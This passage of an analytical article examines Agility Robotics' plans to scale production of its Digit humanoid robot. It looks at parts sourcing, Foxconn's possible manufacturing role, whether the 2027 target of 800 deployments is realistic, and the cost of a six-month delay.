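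This matters less for the current order than the gap between ten and 10,000 suggests. One thousand robots a year is about four per working day, which a modest assembly line could manage if the parts arrived on time. Getting the parts may be harder than assembling the robots, because a single missing battery or gearbox keeps a robot from shipping.

Agility gets about 75% of Digit's parts from within the United States, according to The Robot Report. This limits the company's exposure to tariffs and shipping delays, though it may make the parts more expensive. The batteries come from Nyobolt, a British startup that uses the metal niobium to make them charge faster. Few manufacturers make batteries that can recharge in nine minutes, so Agility would probably struggle to replace Nyobolt quickly. Ordinary batteries would lengthen the charging stops and reduce the working hours that customers pay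 for. The computer that detects people would also be hard to replace, because Agility built its safety system around NVIDIA's hardware.

### What Foxconn might do

Foxconn is confirmed only as an investor. 钛媒体 considers it a possible manufacturer of Digit because it makes electronics for other companies on an enormous scale, but there is no public agreement for it to build the robot.

Foxconn could help without building whole robots, by making circuit boards, cables or metal parts, or by using its buying power to get cheaper components. Agility expects partnerships with suppliers to be one of the main ways to bring the cost of parts down from $150,000. Relying on a partner's existing machinery and trained staff would also explain how Agility could raise output with such a small equipment budget.

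Moving final assembly to Foxconn would be a bigger step. Agility would have to share the design of its actuators, and its engineers would be further from the production line while they were still finding faults in a new robot. It makes more sense to build the first several hundred robots in Salem and bring in a larger manufacturer once the design stops changing.

Foxconn's investment is only weak evidence of a manufacturing deal. Even if Foxconn had bought every share in the sale it led, it would have gained about 8% of Agility. That stake would give it an interest in the company's success but wouldn't commit it to make anything.

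### From ten robots to general availability

Agility fell far short of its 2024 plan for thousands of Digits in 2025, which is a reason for caution about its dates. Its plans for the new robot became more specific during 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What Agility planned |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Upcoming versions of Digit that can work alongside people |
| 4 September | About 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027 |
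| 30 October | First deliveries in the first half of 2027, general availability by the end of that year |

O'Brien reported that Hurst made the June statement to investors. The September figure comes from the S-4, and the October dates come from a filing summarised in secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026).

Early access usually means giving a few customers a product that the maker is still improving. Faults are cheaper to fix at that stage because Agility can change the design before building hundreds of robots. General availability means any customer can order the robot, so Agility needs a steady supply of parts, enough staff to install the robots and a design that no longer changes every few weeks.

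Delivering 800 robots in 2027 is hard to reconcile with this schedule. If Digit 5 becomes generally available only at the end of 2027, almost all of the 800 would have to reach customers during early access. With first deliveries in April, Agility would have to deploy about 89 robots a month for the rest of the year. New Market Pitch estimates that roughly 75 Digits exist worldwide, fewer than Agility would have to deploy each month.

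The plans could be compatible if the customer behind the large order took several hundred robots through early access while everyone else waited until the end of the year. But Digit 5 would then have to pass its first performance tests almost as soon as it arrived. Agility seems more likely to deliver dozens of robots in the first half of 2027 and fall well short of 800 by December.

GXO's decision to start its two new sites with Digit 4 also suggests that its managers are not counting on an early Digit 5.

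Customers would probably forgive a three-month delay if the robot worked well, and Agility has enough cash to wait that long. But at its current rate of spending, Agility would use about $86 million during a six-month delay while collecting almost no rent. The $86 million is more than half the cost of the parts for 1,000 robots, and Agility would probably have to replace it by selling shares or borrowing before Digit 5 was proven.
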